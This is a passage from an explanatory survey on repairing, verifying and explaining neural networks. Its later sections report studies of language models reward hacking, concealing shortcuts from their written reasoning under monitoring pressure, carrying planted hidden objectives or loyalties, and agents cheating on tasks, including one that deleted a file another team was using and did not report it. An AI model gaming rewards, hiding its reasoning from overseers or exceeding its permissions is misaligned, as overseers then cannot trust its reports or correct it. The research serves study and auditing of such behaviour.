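In 17 of the 80 combinations of method and network, the method crashed, did not suit the network's design, or lowered accuracy by more than 10%. These are the averages that You and colleagues give for the other 63:

| What the method changes | Errors fixed (repair rate) | Inputs broken (negative flip rate) | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
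| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

A plain average of the individual repair rates gives about 19.5%, 7.2% and 4.9%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the order is the same. The result for layers comes from only two methods, one of which, 3M-DNN, was only partly applied. The comparison also suits some methods better than others because it counts repairs on new images, whereas REASSURE guarantees a correction only in the linear pieces that contain the listed failures.

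The methods fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 cases. Ten of those 11 came from methods that change the whole model. FSGMix, VERE and GenMuNN never lowered accuracy, but VERE worked on only one network, and GenMuNN fixed nothing on four of its five networks.

### Counting repairs and new errors

The repair rate and the negative flip rate are shares of different totals. You and colleagues print a formula that divides the number of repairs by all test inputs, but their results only make sense as shares of the original errors. Apricot, for example, has a repair rate of over 70% on MNIST, where only 2.1% of the inputs were errors to begin with. The change in accuracy is therefore

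repair rate × original error rate − negative flip rate

Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections disturb it less, shows how much the second term matters. On CIFAR10S it fixed 36.49% of the errors and broke about 12.4% of all inputs:

1. The original network classified 6,554 of the 10,000 test images correctly and 3,446 wrongly.
2. The method repaired 0.3649 × 3,446, or about 1,257 images.
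3. It broke 0.124 × 10,000, or about 1,240 images.

The gain is 17 images, but the reported accuracy fell from 65.54% to 65.48%, which implies a loss of six. By either count, the repairs and new errors nearly cancel out after 323 hours of computation.

The repaired network is about as accurate as the original, but it gets nearly one in five of the cases the original got right wrong. This matters to people who have learned when to trust a system. You et al. give the example of doctors who know the mistakes of an old diagnostic model and may not notice the new ones.

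HUDD did better on the same network. It fixed 28.64% of the errors and broke 6.59% of all inputs, which raised accuracy to 68.82% in about three hours.

A high repair rate matters less when the original network is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to fix. On MNIST, a neuron-level method called INNER fixed 21.9% of the errors, but that was only 23 of 105 images. It also made the network misclassify nearly 90 images it had previously got right, so accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points.

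By the same arithmetic, the negative flip rate of 34.27% that the paper gives for HybridRepair on CIFAR10S is probably a misprint. A rate that high would have cut accuracy roughly in half, but the reported accuracy is 65.10%.

### Larger models

Most methods did worse on the larger networks. Arachne fixed 12.70% of the errors on MNIST, 5.42% on CIFAR-10, 4.29% on CIFAR10S and 0.34% on ImageNet. Apricot's repair rate dropped from over 70% on MNIST to 2.62% on CIFAR10S, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Fine-tuning and retraining on changed data held up best.

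Size may not be the only reason, because the five networks also differ in task, number of classes and original accuracy. None of them is a language model, so the results are weak evidence about how to repair one.

Tools that repair the training set-up instead of the weights have similar problems. In their study of fault localisation, Kim and colleagues also tested AutoTrainer, which detects symptoms such as vanishing gradients and applies standard remedies one at a time. Trying random settings often worked better. GPT-4, now several generations old, suggested better repairs than any of the specialised tools, none of which did consistently well on larger models.

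### Side effects and running time

You et al. also measured how each fix affected robustness, fairness and computing time. No method was in the best group on every measure.

Apricot cut the success rate of adversarial attacks on the MNIST network by 70%, and Editable Training cut it by 80%. Editable Training never made a network easier to attack, but it produced a usable network on only two of the five datasets. Apricot made the UTKFace network slightly easier to attack. HUDD raised accuracy the most but made every network easier to attack, possibly because it overfitted to a small number of failures.

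The fairness measure averages the differences between two groups in true and false positive rates. INNER improved it most, lowering it from about 0.020 to 0.013 between racial groups on UTKFace. But INNER also increased the success rate of attacks on MNIST by 23%. 3M-DNN had the worst fairness result, increasing the difference between groups by 44%.

Both layer-level methods repaired the MNIST network in under 20 seconds. HUDD took about a minute, Apricot nearly 14 hours and Editable Training 78 hours. Apricot is slow because it trains 20 extra networks to work out how to adjust the weights. On ImageNet, INNER took about two hours and HUDD took 12.

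A developer can reduce the side effects of a repair by averaging the repaired network's confidence scores with the original's. If the original gives "cat" 90% and the repaired network gives it 40%, the average is 65% and the answer stays "cat". This prevents a regression if "cat" is right, but it undoes the repair if "cat" was the error. A study by You and colleagues found that five ways of combining the two networks reduced regressions, unfairness and vulnerability to attack while keeping accuracy fairly high. Combining them requires running two networks instead of one.

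Combining different repairs may help too, since Apricot and HybridRepair fixed largely different images.

Tuning can also reduce regressions. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* tried to repair a company's classifier of car images by changing a few weights. It tested 66 settings with ten runs each and found one that caused no regressions. With 660 runs, some of that success could be luck, so the chosen network needs to be checked on new images.

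You et al. counted only wrong predictions as faults. Sun et al. compared SHARPEN with earlier repair tools on other faults, using a score that combines how well a tool repairs the fault with how much accuracy it preserves. SHARPEN scored up to 10.56% higher on backdoors, 5.78% higher on adversarial examples and 11.82% higher on unfairness.

### Four definitions of robustness

Fixes are also hard to compare because they do not all aim at the same property. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, matched four kinds of training to four definitions of robustness. In the table, x0 is the original input, c its correct class and f(x) the network's outputs. Each requirement must hold for every input x within ε of x0:

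| Property | Requirement | Matching training method |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | c has the highest score in f(x) | Data augmentation |
| Strong classification robustness | The probability of c is at least η | Logical constraints |
| Standard robustness | f(x) differs from f(x0) by at most δ | Adversarial training |
| Lipschitz robustness | f(x) differs from f(x0) by at most L times the distance from x0 to x | Lipschitz training |

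Two of the properties imply weaker ones:

- Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because x is never more than ε away from x0.
- Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, because no other class can then have a higher probability. With η = 0.4, the right class could have 42% and a wrong one 50%.

Neither classification property implies standard or Lipschitz robustness, and neither of those implies a classification property. The example network's output around (0.6, 0.2) never changes by more than twice the largest change to an input. The network therefore has Lipschitz robustness there with L = 2 at any radius, and standard robustness with δ = 0.8 at a radius of 0.4. But the point (0.6, 0.6) is within that radius, and the answer there changes to "not clear", so classification robustness fails.

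At a radius of 0.2, every answer is "clear" and classification robustness holds. The output still falls by 0.4 at (0.4, 0.4), so standard robustness with δ = 0.3 fails.

Casadio and colleagues advise avoiding both classification properties where possible, because they can require contradictory answers near a boundary between classes. Standard and Lipschitz robustness avoid this problem but, like the definition by Meng and colleagues, don't specify the correct class. A developer who chooses one of them must therefore also check that the answer at x0 is right and that the permitted change is too small to alter that answer.

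The match between adversarial training and standard robustness is also debatable, because the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues uses the correct label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the worst-case loss is below 0.65, that probability stays above 0.52 everywhere within the radius, which is strong classification robustness.

### Does training for one property help prove another?

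Casadio and colleagues trained small networks, with 30 hidden nodes, to classify clothing and traffic signs. They added a loss for one of three properties and ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images per dataset. The table gives the share of images for which it proved each property at ε = 0.1:

| Property and dataset | Ordinary training | Strong classification loss | Standard robustness loss | Lipschitz loss |
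|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, clothing | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Classification, traffic signs | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Standard, clothing | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Standard, traffic signs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |

Marabou could not prove Lipschitz robustness for any image on any of the networks. Training for Lipschitz robustness still worked best when the goal was to prove standard robustness, a weaker property. Casadio and colleagues recommend training for a stronger property than the one to be proved.

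Some of this advantage comes from the choice of parameters. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz loss allows the output to change by at most 1, while the standard robustness loss allows a change of 10. Setting δ = 1 in the standard robustness loss would have made the comparison fairer.

The Lipschitz loss had little effect on accuracy in slightly larger networks. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.6% on clothing and rose from 92.4% to 93.1% on traffic signs. Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks on the standard and strong classification properties better than networks trained with the standard robustness loss, but their accuracy dropped to 85.1% and 83.5%. Casadio and colleagues did not run the verifier on the adversarially trained networks.

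Data augmentation made the small networks easier to attack than ordinary training did. It helped an 18-layer network, though less than the other methods.

### Surviving attacks and passing proofs

Later work applies logical losses to other specifications. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, trained a controller for a gliding drone. One rule required the drone to pitch up if it was close above its planned path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The ordinary network violated this rule on every random and adversarial test. After training with DL2, the translation of logic into losses described earlier, it satisfied the rule on all random tests and 95.31% of adversarial ones.

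The controller's typical error rose from about 3% to 10% of its output range, so it followed the training data less closely. Flinkow and colleagues add that such loss functions give almost no formal guarantees. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) likewise reports that constraints improved a navigation network but did not guarantee the network would satisfy them.

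The gap between surviving attacks and passing a proof can be very large. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained the same small digit classifier with different logical losses for classification robustness. They attacked each version at ε = 0.2, then ran Marabou on a random subset of the test images for up to 30 seconds per image:

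| Training loss | Accuracy | Survived the attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

Gödel logic has the best result under attack, but Marabou found counterexamples for about 99.6% of the images it checked. The two results probably differ because the attack followed the gradient of the logical loss, which in Gödel logic becomes zero as soon as the constraint holds. The example network had the same problem when its loss was zero for every correct output, and using −y as the loss solved it.

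Quantitative Linear Logic, the new method in the comparison, works similarly to −y. When a constraint holds, the loss becomes negative but keeps its slope, so the attack during training can still find nearby violations. The share proved varied widely between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations on small models.

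The training method that best prepares a network for a proof also depends on the dataset. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) compared ordinary, adversarial and certified training. Certified training with interval bounds reached 78% certified accuracy on MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training did best on CIFAR-10, with 94% certification at small perturbations. This is consistent with the much lower certified accuracies at 8/255 in the verification competition, because proofs get easier as the perturbation radius shrinks.

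### The approaches side by side

The table compares the four approaches with direct repair. Robustness training includes only training on attacks, and formal logic includes training with calculated bounds.

| Approach | What it needs | What it finds | What it fixes | What it guarantees | Where it stops scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding training data | Known failures or expected conditions, labels, and preferably the original data | Nothing new, though clustering can group known failures | Some failures that resemble the added examples | Nothing | When developers cannot anticipate or collect the conditions that matter |
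| Worst-case search and robustness training | A set of allowed changes, a correct answer, and usually access to gradients | Counterexamples, often quickly | Many failures within the chosen set of changes | Nothing, except for the vote in randomised smoothing | Training can take about nine times the usual computation, and large gaps in robust accuracy remain |
| Exhaustive testing | A finite set of inputs and a specification | Every failure in that set | Nothing | The specification holds for every tested input, and for the whole system if it rounds its inputs to that set | Beyond a handful of inputs, since each one multiplies the number of tests |
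| Formal logic | A written specification and a verifier that supports the network | A counterexample, a proof or no answer | Nothing by verification alone; certified training changes the weights | With a sound verifier, the specification holds throughout a region | Many image networks and small transformers still leave cases undecided |
| Direct repair | Access to the weights and a list of failures or faulty regions | Weights that may be responsible | Listed failures, and sometimes similar ones | Provable methods guarantee the listed inputs or regions; search methods guarantee nothing | Search methods fix few errors in large networks, and provable repair of whole regions works mainly with few inputs |

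## Explaining why a network fails

A developer can often repair a failure without knowing its cause, but knowing the cause makes it easier to choose a fix that also removes failures nobody has found yet.

To help with debugging, an explanation must identify a cause, predict further failures and suggest a fix that works. For example, Bak and Tran suspect that one of the ACAS Xu collisions happened because the angle input jumps between −180 and 180 degrees directly behind the aircraft. If so, the advisory should also reverse suddenly in other encounters where an intruder crosses directly behind. Retraining the network with the sine and cosine in place of the angle should remove these reversals, because neither value jumps there. If the reversals continued, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

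An explanation can sound convincing and still fail such tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research groups that analysed the same model on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to make testable predictions and to trace a chain of causes through the network. Among explanations that do both, they prefer those that also predict observations not used to construct them.

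### Scoring the inputs

Input attribution gives each input value a score for its influence on the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. There are many ways to calculate them, and they can disagree even on the example network. At (0.6, 0.2), where the output is 0.5, four common calculations give these scores:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.6 | −0.2 |
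| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |

The gradient weights both inputs equally, because a small change to either one changes the output by the same amount. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a chosen baseline to the input and divides the total change in output between the inputs. With (0.6, 0.6) as the baseline, only x2 changes along the line, so the method attributes the entire increase in output, from −0.1 to 0.5, to x2.

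All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so a developer reading a heatmap needs to know which method produced it and, for some methods, which baseline that method used.

### The horse photographs

The best-known fault found by input attribution is in a classifier that recognised horses partly by a line of text. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both had high accuracy on the test images. The team made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the nodes of each earlier layer in turn until every pixel has a share.

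For some horse pictures, one classifier's heatmap was concentrated on the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright mark. Ordinary testing had missed the classifier's reliance on the tags because the test pictures had them too.

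The heatmap suggested that the network was relying on a tag in the horse pictures, and two experiments confirmed it. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the "horse" score, and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A possible fix is to remove the tags from the training pictures or add them to pictures of other objects.

The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older, non-neural technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The other classifier was a neural network. Its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to its answer.

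However, the neural network had a similar fault with aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the team had padded the borders of those that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps automatically. HUDD also clusters heatmaps, but only for failing inputs, whereas SpRAy can reveal a bad reason for a correct answer. On the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps, which showed the Fisher vector classifier relying on different features: a horse with its rider, riding equipment such as hurdles, source tags in portrait pictures, and source tags in landscape pictures.

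### Testing heatmaps on planted faults

The horse and aeroplane cases show that attribution can find a fault, but not how often it misses one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, measured this by planting faults in image networks and checking whether 15 attribution methods revealed them:

| Fault | How the team planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
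|---|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo | Emphasis on the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Little difference between right and wrong labels |
| Damaged weights | Replaced trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer | Little change for several methods when the later layers were random |
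| Unfamiliar inputs | Ran pictures of clothing through networks trained on other images | Often a similar appearance, but mostly unrelated rankings of the pixels |

The network trained on misleading backgrounds chose the expected animal for 97% of empty backgrounds, so it had learned the shortcut. The team scored each heatmap by its visual similarity to an ideal one, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. When the ideal heatmap highlighted the background evenly, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second version of the ideal, but this test was easier because the team had built that version partly from each method's own heatmap of the empty background.

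The heatmaps were less useful to people. Fifty-four participants acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With the three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, which some participants still recommended. They firmly rejected models with the other faults, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on heatmaps when they cannot judge the answers themselves.

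### When nobody knows what to look for

A heatmap that highlights the background can show participants that something is odd, but in practice a developer may have no picture that contains the misleading signal, or may not recognise it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

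To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of those images switched to the class, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every class and signal. They then compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks on images with the tag. These are the similarities to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, for two of the four attribution methods:

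| Task | Gradient, faulty network | Gradient, normal network | Guided backpropagation, faulty network | Guided backpropagation, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it. On dog breeds, the gradient method highlighted the tag slightly more in the normal network than in the faulty one. A developer who saw such a heatmap could waste time repairing a fault that did not exist.

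On images without the tag or stripes, the heatmaps did not show that the network had learned to rely on those features. The methods also worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the team knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the team included them among the concepts. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer. It helped only if the developer chose a test image that contained the signal.

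A study with 200 participants gave a similar result. Participants who did not know about possible misleading signals did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only the concept activation group rejected the models, with a median rating of 2 out of 5. The median was 3 with the other two explanations and 4 with no explanation.

Some attribution methods may be better than others. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused the planted-background design and found that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients reflected the network's behaviour better than the ordinary version. The researchers had again planted the shortcut, so this result does not establish how well the better method would find an unknown one.

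SpRAy is better evidence because nobody had suspected the padding. However, the images it analysed contained the padding and it compared many heatmaps at once, which gave it an advantage over Adebayo and colleagues' participants. Attribution therefore seems most useful when a developer applies it to a large and varied set of inputs, treats any pattern as a hypothesis, and changes the suspected signal to see whether the network's answer changes.

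### Sufficient reasons

A heatmap carries no guarantee that the highlighted inputs determine the answer. A sufficient reason does. It is a set of input values that fixes the network's decision whatever the other inputs are. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, survey ways to find such sets with verifiers and other logic tools. The simplest procedure frees one input at a time. For the example network at (0.6, 0.2), it goes as follows:

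1. Keep x2 at 0.2 and let x1 take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier proves that the output is always at least 0.1, so x1 can stay free.
2. Free x2 as well. The verifier finds a counterexample at (0.6, 0.6), so x2 must go back to 0.2.

The sufficient reason is x2 = 0.2 alone, which guarantees "clear" for any x1. The value x1 = 0.6 is not sufficient, because the answer becomes "not clear" if x2 rises to 0.6. The gradient gave both inputs equal weight, and gradient times input even ranked x1 higher.

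The procedure always ends with a set from which no input can be dropped, but trying the inputs in a different order may produce a different and possibly smaller set. It needs one verifier query per input, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. These queries are hard to solve because every freed pixel can take any value. A developer can make them easier by letting the inputs vary only within a small distance of the original, but the guarantee then holds only within that distance.

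Fixing an input at one exact value also covers very few cases, so a more general explanation gives a range. The example network outputs "clear" whenever x2 is below 0.55, whatever x1 is. SpEXplAIn, a tool by Kolárik and colleagues, can also find conditions that combine several inputs. It starts from a proof that the network cannot output "not clear" at the given input, and extracts from the proof a broader condition that still rules out that output. For (0.6, 0.2), one valid condition is x1 + x2 < 1.1, which covers 59.5% of all possible inputs.

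Such explanations can also predict failures. Suppose once more that the designer wanted "clear" at (0.6, 0.6). Neither input alone guarantees the wrong answer, since setting the other to zero gives "clear". But the network answers "not clear" whenever both inputs are at least 0.55. These inputs form a square that covers about 20% of all inputs, and the designer can check what the answer should be in the rest of it. If it should be "clear" throughout, raising the final constant to 0.25 corrects (0.6, 0.6) but not (0.8, 0.8), where the output is still −0.35.

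The guarantee concerns only the network's answer and does not identify the weights or training examples responsible for it. It also covers combinations of inputs that may never occur. A few pixels might determine the answer for every realistic photograph, but not when the other pixels are random noise. The sufficient reason would then include many pixels that hardly matter in practice.

### Features and circuits in language models

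A prompt to a language model can contain thousands of tokens, and freeing them one by one with a verifier is far beyond current tools. Different causes can also produce the same behaviour, so looking only at the model's answers is not enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research points out that a model pursuing a long-term goal could behave exactly like one that merely games a test. Researchers therefore try to explain what happens in the hidden layers.

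Simple rules about neurons can help developers explain why a small image network fails. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds such rules by fitting a decision tree to the neurons' outputs. A rule might be that the image shows the digit 1 if one neuron's output is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94. On handwritten digits, such rules were right 99.63% of the time when they applied, but an average rule covered only 60.3% of the images with the feature it detects, such as the digit 1. Combining up to ten rules raised coverage by about 26% on test images and reduced precision by less than 1%. The rules are correlations, so a developer would have to change the neurons' outputs to find out whether those neurons affect the network's answer.

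In a language model, a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the hidden values h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current text. Training penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero. People label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. They can then add or remove the feature while the model runs, which is called steering, and see how the answers change.

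A circuit is a chain of features that leads from the prompt to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

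### Tracing unwanted behaviour

The emergent misalignment experiments were a good test of features because researchers knew which training data had caused the behaviour but not what had changed inside the model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's features before and after the harmful fine-tuning, picked the ones that had strengthened most, and steered with each. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them less common.

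The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the behavioural test still found no misalignment. This explanation meets the requirements for debugging fairly well because it points to a cause inside the model, predicts trouble that an ordinary test misses, and fits the team's finding that a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

A feature's strength can change a lot without affecting the answer. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), OpenAI researchers estimated each feature's effect by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the output with respect to that strength. A feature with a strength of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 contributes about 0.1, while one with a strength of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 contributes about 1.

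They compared these effects between good and bad answers from a single model, so they did not need a copy from before the fault appeared. A feature associated with provocative language had the largest effect both in a case of emergent misalignment and in a case where a model wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the feature's strength, so steering is still necessary to confirm it. It also cannot find a cause that is missing from the feature dictionary.

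Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a fault without being told what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would reward. They first taught it about supposed errors in those scoring models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit.

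Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and adversarial prompts. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed. This shows the value of access, but not how much the autoencoder features contributed, because the successful teams could combine several methods.

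*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of tools that examine a model's internals. It contains 56 language models in which researchers planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which the models do not admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, and did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts and needed no access to the weights. Tools for examining the hidden layers sometimes helped, but several tools that had worked well in isolation did not help the agent find more of the behaviours. Models trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour were easier to investigate than those trained on examples of it.

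### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the easiest explanation to read, and it can reveal a fault directly, for example if a model writes that it will make a failing test pass by changing the test. But training shapes the reasoning as well as the answer, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning describes what led to the answer.

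Researchers can check whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a question, selecting the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and seeing whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now several generations old. The circuit study by Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a model's internal computation and its written explanation. When a user suggested an answer to a hard arithmetic problem, the model worked backwards from the suggestion but wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation.

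Training can make the mismatch worse. A model may learn to take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If developers penalise the model for writing about shortcuts, it can reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that strong pressure of this kind led a model to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

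Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms for shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
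| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was taking far fewer shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that this number rose by 26%, as the signs of shortcuts in its solutions did. The shortcuts it didn't mention would then have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. These counts are rough because the signs measure shortcuts only indirectly.

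In a comparable run, the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the model wrote about shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Here the explanation lies in the training process, which developers can change directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a general framework for looking for such causes, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which pressures make a trait more or less common while a model trains on rewards. If developers use it to trace a rise in shortcuts to one part of the reward, they can change that part and train again to see whether the model takes fewer.

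## Showing that a system works in operation and why

After a developer fixes the cause of a failure, someone still has to decide whether the system is good enough to use. That decision depends on how often the system will fail in operation, and testing can estimate this only within limits.

### What failure-free tests support

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. If a developer draws n test inputs independently from the same source, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. A clean run counts against any p that would make it very unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5%, the largest p that remains plausible solves

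(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.06%. The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were 0.06% or more, all 5,000 tests would pass at most 5% of the time.

A single failure in the 5,000 raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.095%, and two failures raise it to 0.13%.

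Such a test also rejects many networks that are good enough. A network that fails on 0.03% of inputs, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. To have a 95% chance, a network would need a failure rate of about 0.001%, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

Testing alone cannot practically show that a failure rate is very low, because the number of tests needed grows as the rate shrinks. Under European guidance for large aircraft, any failure leading to a catastrophe should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. To show this by testing, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

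Simulation is faster, but it only shows how the system behaves in the simulator, and it can miss rare failures. In Bak and Tran's random encounters with a shrinking altitude difference, about seven in 150 million ended in a near mid-air collision. At that rate, a run of 10 million encounters, the number Julian and colleagues used, would have a 63% chance of containing none.

### When tests stop representing use

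The formula makes three assumptions, each of which can fail: the tests are independent, they resemble real use, and the system in use is the one the developer tested.

Test frames from the same video are often not independent. If 5,000 frames come from 50 drives, and a network that misreads one frame tends to misread the others from that drive, the frames provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests. The limit is then about 6% instead of 0.06%.

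A shift in use can make the example network fail more often than its test results would lead us to expect. Suppose that "clear" is the right answer for every input. The network then makes no mistakes while x2 is below 0.55, so 5,000 tests from that range would all pass. Above 0.55, it fails on 67.5% of inputs. If 1% of the inputs in use were spread evenly over that higher range, the overall failure rate would be 0.675%, or 11 times the limit that the tests seemed to support.

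The limit also applies only to the weights the developer tested. A repair can cause regression faults, so the count has to restart at zero. If the developer used the results from the 5,000 inputs to make the repair, rerunning those inputs is not enough, because the repaired network may fit them better than it fits new ones.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports measured failure rates for language models working as agents. One of its benchmarks measures how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent cheats if it interferes with how its work is scored, meets a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or does something it is not allowed to do. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a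 shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The company tested 20 models, among them these seven:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

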